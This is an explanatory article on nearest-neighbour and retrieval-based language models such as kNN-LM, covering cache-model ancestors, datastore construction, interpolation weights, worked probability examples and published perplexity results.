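# Nearest-neighbour and nonparametric language models: looking up stored text during generation

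## What is a language model that looks up stored text?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word that might come next, and it can write by picking one word after another. Most language models compute these probabilities using only their weights, the numbers in a neural network that training sets. A smaller group also searches a store of text while running. The search returns passages or phrases that resemble the text in progress, and the model uses them to adjust the probabilities of the next word, fill a gap or copy a whole phrase.

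These designs go by several names, including nearest-neighbour, retrieval-based and nonparametric language models. The best known is kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Generalization through Memorization*, though its predecessors date back to speech recognition in the 1980s. Much of the appeal is that people can read, add to and replace the stored text, which is hard to do with text whose influence is spread across billions of weights.

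### Predicting the next token

Modern language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In the book's example of prediction, a model given the prefix "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and computes new probabilities for the longer prefix.

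Inside the network, the text so far (the context) becomes a single list of numbers, the hidden vector. In the model to which Khandelwal and colleagues added their lookup, it has 1,024 entries. The network also holds an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, which is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. BERT, a well-known early model, has a vocabulary of 30,000. Multiplying the hidden vector and an output vector entry by entry and adding up the results (a dot product) gives that token a score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

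p(w | context) = exp(h · o(w)) / Σ exp(h · o(v))

Here h is the hidden vector, o(w) is the output vector of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only tokens in the vocabulary can get any probability, and each of them gets more than zero.

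A model can still produce a word that is not on its list by spelling it out from smaller pieces, called tokens, but for a rare word it must then predict several tokens correctly in a row. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses this as part of its case that a softmax over a finite vocabulary handles rare words badly. Its examples are Thessaloniki, which takes four tokens, and 반포대교, the Korean name of a bridge in Seoul, which takes twelve. If each token had a probability of 0.8, the four-token word would have a probability of 0.41 and the twelve-token word 0.07.

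For models that search stored text, the hidden vector matters more than the softmax. Contexts that call for similar continuations tend to get similar vectors. An English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" lead to much the same next words without knowing the titles of his novels. Khandelwal and colleagues use this example to split language modelling into two problems, encoding the context and predicting from the encoding, and hypothesise that encoding is easier. If so, a model can find stored contexts whose vectors are close to the current one and check which tokens followed them.

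### Measuring prediction: perplexity

The usual score for a language model is its perplexity on text it did not train on, where lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to the true next token.

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that, the perplexity, is 4. Equivalently, the product of the probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. If a lookup raises the probability of the third token from 1/8 to 1/2, the product becomes 1/16 and the perplexity falls to 2.52, so a large gain on one hard token can lower the perplexity considerably.

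A model's perplexity is infinite if it assigns probability zero to even one token that actually comes next in the text. Predictions computed only from a few stored examples assign probability zero to every token missing from those examples, which is one reason to mix them with the predictions of an ordinary model.

Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple word-counting models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal. Perplexity on held-out articles was 962 for the model that ignored context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two. They warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and that a lower perplexity usually goes with better results on practical tasks but does not guarantee them.

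### Continuing a text or filling a gap

The models described so far run from left to right, predicting each token only from earlier ones. A masked model fills a gap in the middle of a text, using the words on both sides. Given "The ___ of Walden Pond is so beautifully blue", it should put a high probability on "water". BERT learned to recover a random 15% of the tokens in its training text. Most of these were replaced with a special mask token, some were swapped for random words, and a few were left alone. As before, the model computes a hidden vector at the gap, then scores and a softmax over the vocabulary.

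Masked models produce good vectors because each vector draws on the whole sentence. Jurafsky and Martin write that such models "are not used for generation" and serve mainly for interpretative tasks such as sorting texts by topic or sentiment. One obstacle to generation is that a standard mask stands for one token. A gap that should hold "Thessaloniki" would need four masks, and the model cannot determine that number in advance. NPM, a masked model by Min and colleagues, avoids this problem by retrieving a phrase of any length from a body of text.

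### Weights or stored examples

A parametric model predicts from a fixed set of parameters, however much data it was trained on. A nonparametric model predicts from the data available to it and grows as that data grows. It can still have parameters. NPM, for example, has 354 million in the network that turns text into vectors, but it has no fixed set of output weights to turn vectors back into words. Language models that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in a corpus, which predate neural ones, were nonparametric too.

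One reason to keep a store of text, rather than rely only on a network's weights, is that it preserves rare facts. A name that occurs once in the training text changes the weights only slightly, but a store keeps it exactly. Another reason is that a store is easier to update. Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, point out that further training on new text is slow and can make a network lose what it learned from the old text, whereas adding entries to a store requires no training. They also note that nonparametric models on their own perform much worse than fully trained networks, so they combine the two.

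A store also makes it easier to name sources, because each entry can carry a pointer to the document it came from. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on generating text with evidence and counts 126 approaches that draw on outside text and 25 that rely on the model's weights. But the pointers help only if the system passes them on, and standard systems that retrieve passages before answering do not cite those passages unless someone adds a mechanism for it.

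Finally, the owner of a store can delete an entry, but there is no comparable way to delete a sentence from a model's weights. Deleting the entry doesn't change the weights, so if the base model trained on the same text, some of it may remain there.

### The ancestors: cache models

A word that has appeared once in a document is much more likely to appear again. The word "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the text on the Wikipedia page about tigers, compared with 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Speech researchers had used this pattern since the late 1980s by keeping a cache of recent words and raising their probability. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) applied the idea to neural networks.

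Their cache stores a pair for each position in the text so far: the hidden vector at that position, h(i), and the word that came next. To predict a new word, the program compares the current hidden vector, h(t), with every stored one:

cache(w) ∝ Σ exp(θ h(t) · h(i)), summed over the positions i where the next word was w

θ controls how much closeness counts. At zero, every stored position weighs the same, so the cache just counts recent words. As θ increases, the closest contexts get more of the weight. The final prediction is a weighted average, p(w) = (1 − λ) · model(w) + λ · cache(w), where λ is the share given to the cache. This requires no training because the hidden vectors already exist.

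On WikiText-2, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, a cache of 100 words cut perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6, and a cache of 2,000 words cut it to 68.9. The gain was smaller with a better base model. After the network trained on about fifty times as much text, the larger cache cut perplexity from 48.7 to 40.8, an improvement of 16% instead of 30%.

The same paper reports mixed results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel. The cache reduced perplexity from 4,088 to 138 on the main set but raised it from 94 to 129 on a control set. The missing word occurs earlier in the passage in more than 83% of the main set but only 14% of the control set. A fixed λ helps when the answer is in the cache but does harm when it is not, so Grave and colleagues suggested letting λ depend on the context.

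*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016), published a few months earlier, had already described a network trained to divide its probability between the ordinary vocabulary and words copied from the recent text. The network assigns probability to the recent words and to an extra entry, the sentinel. The sentinel's share goes to the vocabulary, so the split varies from word to word. The network's perplexity was only slightly lower than the untrained cache's: 70.9 against 72.1 on the Penn Treebank, a standard set of newspaper text, and 80.8 against 81.6 on WikiText-2 at the same cache size.

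Both designs looked back over a few hundred or a few thousand words. In 2017, Grave and colleagues removed this limit by storing every word seen so far, up to millions. They compressed the stored vectors and used a fast approximate search to find the 1,024 nearest entries. They trained a network on news from 2007 and tested it on later years. On news from 2011, the network's perplexity was 268.8 alone, 265.2 with a cache of recent words and 214.3 with the unlimited store. The cache helped little because the dataset's sentences were shuffled, so the previous few were unrelated to the current one.

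Short caches lost most of their value once transformers, the networks behind current language models, replaced recurrent networks, because transformers can learn to copy recent words by themselves. When Khandelwal and colleagues added the 2016 cache to a strong transformer, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell only from 18.65 to 18.27. Their own contribution was to fill the store with the transformer's training data, which was not in its input.

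### Four places where stored text can enter

Suppose a model has to complete "Hagios Demetrios is a church in", and the store holds a passage about the church containing the words "the patron saint of Thessaloniki" (adapted from an example by Min and colleagues). Three reviews, *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024), *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) and *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), list the same three places where the passage can enter the model: its input, its inner layers and its output probabilities. Models that copy their output from the store add a fourth place.

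The common form is retrieval in the prompt, where the system searches the store for a passage, puts it before the unfinished sentence and runs the model on the combined text. The method doesn't change the model, so it suits commercial models whose inner layers and probabilities outsiders cannot access. However, the passages take up space in the input, which has a maximum length.

When retrieval happens in the inner layers, the network uses an encoded version of the passage to compute the hidden vector for the sentence, and the passage stays out of the prompt. RETRO works this way. *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* recommends this approach when a model must take in many passages, but the network must be built with the right connections.

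When the lookup adjusts the output probabilities, the base model first makes its prediction without the passage. The search then compares the model's hidden vector with stored ones. If the position just before "Thessaloniki" is among the nearest, the first token of that name gains probability. kNN-LM does this with the same kind of weighted average as the cache models. The method works with most models without further training. According to the same survey, its weakness is that the model has little capacity to reason about what the search found, because the lookup can only favour tokens that followed similar contexts.

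The remaining option is to output the stored text itself. Given the sentence with a gap at the end, NPM searches for a phrase to fill it and inserts "Thessaloniki" whole. Phrase-copying generators append such phrases to a text as they write it. Min and colleagues describe NPM as an extreme version of the nearest-neighbour approach, with no probabilities from a base model mixed in. Copying whole phrases means the four-token name takes one choice instead of four, but the model can only produce phrases that occur in the store.

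## How does a nearest-neighbour language model work?

Like the 2016 cache, kNN-LM adds a lookup to a trained language model and averages the model's probabilities with those from the lookup. But it fills its store in advance, by running the model once over a body of text and saving one entry for every token. The "k" is the number of entries each search returns, and "NN" stands for nearest neighbours.

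### Building the datastore

Each entry pairs a key with a value. Suppose the text contains "The novel Emma was written by Jane Austen". When the model reaches "by", it computes a vector for everything up to that point. The program saves this vector as the key and the next token, "Jane", as the value. One step later it saves the vector for the text up to "Jane" with the value "Austen". If c(i) is the context before token w(i), then

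key(i) = f(c(i)), value(i) = w(i)

where f is the part of the network that turns a context into a vector.

Khandelwal and colleagues built a store with 103 million entries, one for each token in the training part of WikiText-103. The network computed each key from at least 1,536 preceding tokens, so a key reflects a few pages of an article, not only the last few words. Making the entries took a single pass over the text, which requires a fraction of the computation of one round of training on it.

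A token has one datastore entry for each time it occurs in the stored text, as *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out. An ordinary output layer has one vector per token, so Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, describe the datastore as a very large output layer with many vectors for each token. Their datastore had nearly 150 million entries, about 5,000 times the size of the vocabulary.

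The stored text can be the model's training text or text it never trained on. To add a document, the program runs the model over it and appends the new entries. The keys can only be used with the network that produced them, because another network would compute a different vector for the same context.

Comparing the current vector with 103 million keys for every token would be slow. Khandelwal and colleagues used the open-source search library FAISS to group the keys into 4,096 clusters and search compressed copies of the keys in only the 32 clusters closest to the current vector. Even with such shortcuts, *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) reported that kNN-LM was 10 to 30 times slower than its base model.

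### From neighbours to probabilities

To predict the next token after a text x, the base model computes its usual probability, p_LM(y | x), for every token y. The same pass produces the query f(x), a vector from the same layer as the keys. The search then returns the k entries whose keys are closest to the query. Khandelwal and colleagues measured closeness by squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' components.

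A softmax over the negative distances turns the neighbours into probabilities. If d(i) is the distance to neighbour i, then

p_kNN(y | x) = Σ exp(−d(i)/τ) over neighbours with value y ÷ Σ exp(−d(i)/τ) over all k neighbours

Neighbours with the same value pool their shares, and a token that follows none of the neighbours gets zero. Finally, the program mixes the two distributions:

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

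This is nearly the formula of the 2016 cache, with squared distance in place of the dot product. The 2019 version had no temperature τ, as a footnote in *GNN-LM* (2021) mentions, which is equivalent to setting τ = 1. Xu and colleagues found that τ = 1 is close to the best value in the original setting, which hid how much the temperature can matter. In some of their other settings, the best temperature improved perplexity by up to 3.7% over the default.

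### A worked example

Suppose the text so far is "The novel Middlemarch was written by". The base model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.20, "George" 0.10 and "Mary" 0.02, and spreads the rest over other tokens. The correct next token is "George", for George Eliot, the pen name of Mary Ann Evans. Suppose also that the search returns three neighbours, with squared distances of 1, 2 and 1.5, and that τ is 1.

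| Neighbour's value | Squared distance d | exp(−d) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| George | 1 | 0.368 | 0.507 |
| George | 2 | 0.135 | 0.186 |
| Mary | 1.5 | 0.223 | 0.307 |

The exponentials add up to 0.726, and dividing by that sum gives the shares in the last column. "George" gets 0.507 + 0.186 = 0.693, "Mary" gets 0.307 and "Charles" gets nothing. Mixing then gives:

| Token | Base model | Neighbours | Mixed, λ = 0.25 | Mixed, λ = 0.65 |
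|---|---|---|---|---|
| George | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0.248 | 0.485 |
| Mary | 0.02 | 0.307 | 0.092 | 0.207 |
| Charles | 0.20 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.070 |

With λ = 0.25, "George" overtakes "Charles" as the most probable token. Any λ above about 0.13 would have been enough.

The temperature τ controls how much the distances count. At τ = 10 the three neighbours weigh almost the same, and the share of "George" falls to 0.667 because two of the three have that value. At τ = 0.5 it rises to 0.755 because the closest neighbour dominates.

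For any value of λ, mixing raises a token's probability whenever the neighbours give it a higher probability than the base model does. This includes wrong tokens, such as "Mary" here. The possible gains are much larger than the possible losses. With λ = 0.25, no token can lose more than a quarter of its probability, so its negative log-probability rises by at most 0.29. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the neighbours give it 1, mixing raises its probability to 0.26, which lowers its negative log-probability by 3.25.

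This is why the lookup can help on average even if it makes predictions worse for most tokens. In *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara (2022) paired GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with a store of a billion Wikipedia tokens and tested it on seven other kinds of text. The neighbours gave the true token a higher probability than the language model did on only 26% to 34% of tokens. Mixing the two predictions still lowered perplexity on all seven.

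Mixing in the base model's probabilities also keeps the perplexity finite. On scientific papers, the true next token was missing from the 1,000 nearest Wikipedia neighbours 22% of the time, so the neighbours alone would have given it a probability of zero in those cases.

In one example from Khandelwal and colleagues, a test passage about a 19th-century New Zealand rugby tour ends "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The base model gave that word a probability of 0.124. The neighbours gave it 0.998, nearly all from one stored sentence about the same tour, while other stored contexts that also ended in "impact on the" got 0.00012 or less. Mixing the base model's and neighbours' probabilities at λ = 0.25 gives 0.34.

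In another case, a passage about a singer's first operatic role ends with "Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". Several neighbours supported "Carmen", including a sentence about Mahler's additions to an opera house's repertoire, which contributed a probability of 0.356, and one about London premieres, which contributed 0.069. A sentence about a piano piece based on Bizet's themes put 0.094 on "opera" instead. Altogether, the neighbours gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624, compared with 0.167 from the base model.

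### Choosing the key, the neighbours and the distance

The choice of key makes a large difference. In the last layer of a transformer, an attention step gathers information from the earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Khandelwal and colleagues tested six vectors from this layer as keys, including the feed-forward network's output, which is a natural candidate because it goes to the softmax. On the validation part of WikiText-103 (text set aside for choosing settings), perplexity was 17.96 without a datastore, 17.07 with that output as the key, and 16.06 with the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward network.

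Moving the key back by one step roughly doubled the gain. Skipping the normalisation, which rescales the vector, lost most of the difference (17.06). Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward network mainly helps predict the next token, while the attention step contributes more to representing the context.

Other studies have found the same result in different models. Xu and colleagues trained their own base model, which had a perplexity of 21.75. Using the earlier vector lowered this to 19.17, while using the output of the feed-forward network lowered it to 20.73. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that the earlier vector was the best of those they compared in GPT-2, using a store of 10 million entries.

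More neighbours helped at every size that Khandelwal and colleagues tried, up to the 1,024 they used, though eight were enough to beat the best published result at the time. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, report the best fixed λ for several values of k on the same validation text:

| Neighbours (k) | Best fixed λ | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | – | 17.96 |
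| 1 | 0.05 | 17.10 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 16.66 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 16.31 |
| 1,024 | 0.25 | 16.06 |

A single neighbour puts all its probability on one token. It helps only when that token is correct, so the best weight λ for the neighbours' distribution is small. As k grows, the distribution covers more of the plausible tokens, and λ can be larger.

λ also depends on the text in the store. Khandelwal and colleagues chose it by trying values on validation text. The best was 0.25 on WikiText-103, where the model and the store came from the same articles, and 0.65 when the store held a kind of text that the model had not trained on. The best λ also rose with the size of the store.

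The choice of distance measure affects perplexity less than the precision of the distances does. Xu and colleagues got a perplexity of 19.10 with a dot product and 19.17 with squared distance. Khandelwal and colleagues got 16.06 when they used compressed keys only to find the neighbours, and 16.5 when they also used them to compute the probabilities.

### The 2019 results

Khandelwal and colleagues used the same transformer design throughout, with 247 million weights. The table shows its perplexity on test text with and without a datastore.

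| Test text | Base model trained on | Datastore | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | The same training text | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | Books | The same training text | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Books | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

In the first two rows, the store contains only the model's training text, so the improvement does not come from extra data. The WikiText-103 result was a record at the time, and adding the 2016 cache lowered it to 15.79.

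The result in the third row was better than the 15.17 reached by the same network trained on all 3 billion tokens, so looking up the larger collection worked better than training on it. A store of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the fully trained model, and performance was still improving at 3 billion. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that a relatively small training set could teach a network to represent contexts, and that the network could then use a large store to predict the next word.

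That conclusion is less certain than the measurements, because both networks had 247 million weights and Khandelwal and colleagues only doubled the training length for the larger corpus. A bigger network might have made better use of 3 billion tokens. The experiment shows that, at a fixed network size, adding a store can improve predictions more than adding training data, although the store is far larger than the network.

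The last row concerns domain adaptation, which means making a model work on a kind of text it was not trained on. A model trained on Wikipedia predicted books badly. Swapping in a store made from books cut its perplexity by 14 points without further training, but its perplexity was still well above the 11.89 of a model trained on books. One base model can therefore be used for several domains, with a separate store for each.

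These models are old and small by current standards. Xu and colleagues tried base models of 82 million to 774 million weights and found larger gains with the smaller ones. Some of the gain on WikiText-103 came from long passages that appeared in both the store and the test articles. When Drozdov and colleagues removed stored contexts that shared eight or more consecutive tokens with the evaluation text, test perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, close to the base model's 18.65.

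*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) still uses the 2019 key and λ = 0.25, in a study of how models handle grammar with rare words. With 16 neighbours, the perplexity of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, fell from 13.68 to 11.60. For a smaller model trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech, it fell only from 14.88 to 14.30. *kNNProxy* (2026) uses the lookup to help detect machine-written text. The store brings one model's probabilities closer to those of a stronger model, so a detector can use the first model in place of the second.

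### A datastore, fine-tuning or both

The usual way to adapt a model to a new domain is fine-tuning, or training it a little further on text from that domain. Fine-tuning changes the vectors the network produces, so they may no longer match the keys already in kNN-LM's store. Recomputing a billion keys for each domain would take a lot of computing and storage.

Bhardwaj and colleagues avoided this with adapters, small modules inserted into each layer that learn while the original weights stay frozen. The adapters added 0.7% to the size of GPT-2. They expected the adapted network's vectors to stay compatible with the old keys, and the results support this. On scientific papers, the true next token was among the Wikipedia neighbours for 77.5% of tokens before fine-tuning and 79.9% after.

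Their full system also used a second, smaller store made from the new domain, and took 500 neighbours from each. A small network, the rescorer, then adjusted the neighbours' scores. It learned from examples in which one neighbour had the right next token and ten others did not. This replaced the assumption that squared distance alone is the best guide to which neighbour to trust. The table compares the perplexity of the different approaches:

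| Domain | GPT-2 | Fine-tuning only | Domain store only | Full system | Tokens in domain store (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (XSum) | 22.45 | 18.95 | 17.01 | 14.71 | 99.5 |
| News (XL-Sum) | 24.87 | 21.84 | 19.39 | 17.53 | 100.0 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 22.15 | 16.09 | 14.71 | 11.95 | 1.0 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 56.83 | 24.97 | 24.38 | 17.47 | 77.3 |
| Government reports (GovReport) | 19.32 | 14.72 | 14.87 | 12.79 | 10.5 |
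| Literature (BookSum) | 21.15 | 20.45 | 20.60 | 19.42 | 4.5 |
| Conversations (SAMSum) | 46.86 | 32.26 | 39.99 | 31.18 | 0.4 |

The store alone beat fine-tuning in four of the seven domains. It did much worse on conversations, where it had only 400,000 tokens to search. The full system had the lowest perplexity in every domain, on average 17.1% lower than fine-tuning alone and 16% lower than the store alone.

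Most of that improvement came from using a fine-tuned model with a domain store, which cut perplexity by about 14% on average compared with fine-tuning alone, even without the Wikipedia store and the rescorer. The Wikipedia store is more useful when domain text is scarce. In a test on news, the share of true next tokens among the neighbours fell sharply as the domain store shrank, but stayed almost level when the search also covered Wikipedia.

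### Letting the retrieval weight vary

As with the cache, using a single λ for every token is a compromise. The mixture is a weighted average, so the best λ for any one token is always 0 or 1, depending on which distribution gives the true token the higher probability. Xu and colleagues calculated that choosing the best λ for each token would lower perplexity to 14.23, compared with 19.17 for the best fixed λ. No real system can do this, since it requires knowing the true token in advance, but the result suggests that there is plenty of room for improvement.

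Drozdov and colleagues used the closest neighbour's similarity to the query to estimate how good the search results were. They sorted the validation tokens by this similarity, divided them into 32 equal groups and chose the best λ for each group from values between 0.05 and 0.95. At test time the program uses the λ of the group that the current query falls into. This method doesn't require training a network, and choosing all 32 values takes less than five minutes once the search results are saved.

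A varying λ lowered test perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50, or nearly 4%. On the validation text, it reached 15.90 with 64 neighbours, better than a fixed λ with 1,024. On PG-19, a collection of books, perplexity fell only from 43.93 to 43.58. On WikiText-103 with the overlapping passages removed, it fell only from 18.05 to 18.03. A varying λ is most useful when the quality of the matches differs a lot from one token to the next, as it does when some test passages have a near-copy in the store and others do not.

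Other methods take their signal from different places. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* trains a small network to predict λ from the query alone. According to Drozdov and colleagues, this ignores whether the search found anything useful, but it allows the program to skip the search entirely when the predicted λ is low. In machine translation, the system in *Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2021) uses a small network to decide for each token how far to rely on the retrieved neighbours. *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) does without training and computes the weight from the distance d₀ to the closest neighbour:

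λ = max(0, 1 − d₀/τ)

In the Middlemarch example, d₀ is 1, so a temperature of 4 would give λ = 0.75. If the closest neighbour were at a distance of 4 or more, λ would be zero and the prediction would come entirely from the base model.

*kNN-Adapter* (2023) computes a separate λ for each token in the vocabulary from the neighbours and the base model's probabilities. In the example, such a system could give "George" a high λ while leaving the probability of "Charles" nearly unchanged. The resulting probabilities no longer add up to one, so the program has to rescale them.

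### Deriving the weight from theory

Two papers from 2026 ask what the weight should be in principle. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A Note on k-NN Gating in RAG*, study a simplified system that must choose between the base model and the neighbours for each query. In their model every neighbour has an equal vote, and distance enters through a trust score w, the average of exp(−d) over the neighbours. The score is near 1 when the neighbours are close and near 0 when they are far away. The best rule is to use the neighbours when

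cost(neighbours) + ζ(1 − w) < cost(base model)

Here the cost is the expected negative log-probability of the true answer, and ζ sets the penalty for distant neighbours.

Suppose "George" is certain to be the next token in the Middlemarch example. The base model's loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. Two of the three neighbours are followed by "George", so their loss is −ln(2/3) = 0.41. The trust score is 0.726/3 = 0.24, so the penalty added to the neighbours' loss is (1 − 0.24)ζ = 0.76ζ. The rule picks the neighbours if ζ is below about 2.5 and the base model otherwise.

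This rule is hard to apply to language for two reasons. First, the losses depend on the true probabilities of the next token, which a running system has to estimate. Second, if any possible next token is missing from the neighbours, their loss is infinite, so the rule always picks the base model. At most positions in a text, some plausible word will be missing. Biau and Boyer also allow a λ between 0 and 1, which avoids the infinite loss, but they work out the theory mainly for the all-or-nothing choice. Their tests used synthetic data and images of handwritten digits, where there are only ten possible answers. The combined system classified 95.4% of the digits correctly, against 94.4% for the neighbours alone and 93.3% for a base model trained on deliberately corrupted labels.

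They recommend the standard statistical rule of setting the number of neighbours to the square root of the number of entries. For a store of 103 million entries, that would be about 10,000, ten times the number Khandelwal and colleagues used.

Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, study when a model should rely on what followed the exact context and when on what followed similar ones. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra negative log-probability from using an estimate instead of the true distribution. If a context has occurred n times and d different words can follow it, an estimate from its own counts has an error of about (d − 1)/(2n). Borrowing the distribution of a similar context gives an error of Δ, the KL divergence between the two contexts' next-word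 distributions. A weighted average of the two estimates can do as well as the better one.

Suppose 21 words can follow a context and a similar context lies at Δ = 0.1. After 20 occurrences, the error from the context's own counts is about 0.5, so it is better to borrow from the similar context. After 1,000 occurrences, the error is about 0.01, and borrowing would increase it. The proof uses the fact that a mixture's error is never greater than the weighted average of the two errors, then puts all the weight on the smaller one. It therefore gives no particular reason to choose an intermediate weight such as 0.25. In their experiments, Balasundaram and colleagues instead spread the weight over several similar words, giving more to those with a lower estimated error.

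They also prove a version of the idea behind kNN-LM, that contexts with similar vectors have similar continuations. A token's score is the dot product of the context vector and the token's output vector. If two context vectors are a distance r apart, each token's score therefore differs by at most L · r between them, where L is the length of the longest output vector, and the divergence between the two next-token distributions is at most 2L · r. This result applies to the vector that enters the softmax, whereas kNN-LM takes its keys from one step earlier. It also applies only to the network's probabilities, which may differ from those of real text.

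Balasundaram and colleagues tested the method on bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it. On WikiText-103, borrowing from 50 similar words lowered a crude model's perplexity from about 700 to 520 and a better model's from about 310 to 295. They write that extending the method to longer contexts would require a fast nearest-neighbour search over context vectors and careful estimates of the weights.

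## Why does looking up stored text improve prediction?

A lookup naturally helps when the store holds text the base model never trained on. It also helped in the 2019 experiments on WikiText-103, where the store held only the model's training text and perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12. The gain must therefore come from how the lookup uses the text. Researchers have looked for the cause in the network's weights, its output layer, the search and the kinds of words that benefit.

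### Similar contexts and rare patterns

The original explanation is the hypothesis that encoding a context is easier than predicting the next word from it. Khandelwal and colleagues read through cases where the neighbours did much better than the base model. Most involved rare patterns: facts, names and sentences that nearly duplicate one in the training text. In one case, a passage about Anzac Day says that thousands of people gather at memorials each year "to", and the next word is "honour". The base model gave that word a probability of 0.025, while the neighbours gave it 0.995, nearly all from one training passage with almost the same wording. On this account, the network could not predict the word from its weights, but it computed similar vectors for the two passages, so the lookup found the word.

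Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from matching rare strings of words. If so, a model that counts short word sequences should provide it too. Mixing such a model with the transformer improved perplexity by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for the lookup.

The other possibility was that the network had memorised too little. They trained a second network without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from fitting the training text too closely. The second network learned to predict its training text perfectly, but its perplexity on validation text was 28.59, against 17.96 for the ordinary one. Mixing the two networks' predictions improved perplexity by only 0.1 points. Xu and colleagues got a similar result with a network trained for 92 extra passes over the text. Its perplexity was 1,703, and mixing it with the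 base model lowered perplexity only from 21.75 to 21.73. A network can therefore memorise a whole corpus, but its vectors then become much less useful on new text. kNN-LM avoids this by keeping the memorised text outside the network.

Near-copies account for much of the gain on Wikipedia text. About three quarters of the improvement on WikiText-103 disappeared when Drozdov and colleagues removed overlapping passages from the store. Their filter also dropped the text around each match, up to a window of 200 tokens. On PG-19, a collection of books, 85% of the gain remained after the same filtering. Perplexity was 50.95 without a lookup, 43.93 with the full store and 44.97 with the filtered one.

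Looser matches can help too. In a novel by Saki, the word after "laying his hand" is "affectionately". The closest neighbour in the filtered store continues with "on", but the eleventh closest, from a 1908 novel, continues with "affectionately".

Lookup also helps with more than names and facts. Drozdov and colleagues sorted the WikiText-103 validation tokens by part of speech and found some improvement in every category. The improvement was largest in the categories where the base model did worst, which were adjectives, adverbs, nouns, numbers, proper nouns and verbs. For adjectives, lookup lowered perplexity by 16.3% from the base model's 105.37.

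### A second output layer

Xu and colleagues analysed the lookup as a second output layer. It differs from the ordinary one in how many vectors each token has, which hidden vector it uses, how it measures closeness, and whether it ignores all but the nearest entries. Each can be changed separately.

In their main experiment they removed the store. In its place they put a matrix of the same size as the ordinary output layer, with one vector per token, and trained it on the same text while keeping the rest of the network fixed. The matrix took as input the vector that kNN-LM uses for its keys, which comes from slightly earlier in the network than the final one. On its own, this second output layer was worse than the first, with a perplexity of 22.58 against 21.75. Mixing the two gave 20.35. The table compares this with other versions, all mixed with the base model and all using the dot product:

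| Added to the base model | Vectors per token | Perplexity using the earlier vector | Perplexity using the final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 21.75 | 21.75 |
| Trained matrix | 1 | 20.35 | 20.69 |
| Trained matrix | 9 | 20.70 | 20.57 |
| Datastore | about 5,000 on average | 19.10 | 21.10 |

Xu and colleagues credit the small matrix with about 55% of the lookup's gain (the figures in the table give 53%). This part of the gain needs no stored examples or search, because it comes from averaging two predictions that start from different vectors in the same network. The last row is consistent with this, since a full datastore that uses the same vector and measure of closeness as the ordinary output layer does worse than the small matrix.

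The other half does seem to need the datastore. Perplexity fell almost in a straight line as Xu and colleagues enlarged the datastore, and it was still falling between 90% and 100% of the full size. Giving each token more trained vectors did not have the same effect, as the table shows. They suspect that several vectors for one token, trained the same way, end up close together and add little. They also tried giving more vectors to frequent or difficult words, and grouping the datastore's entries into two or three clusters per vocabulary token, few enough to train further, but neither did better.

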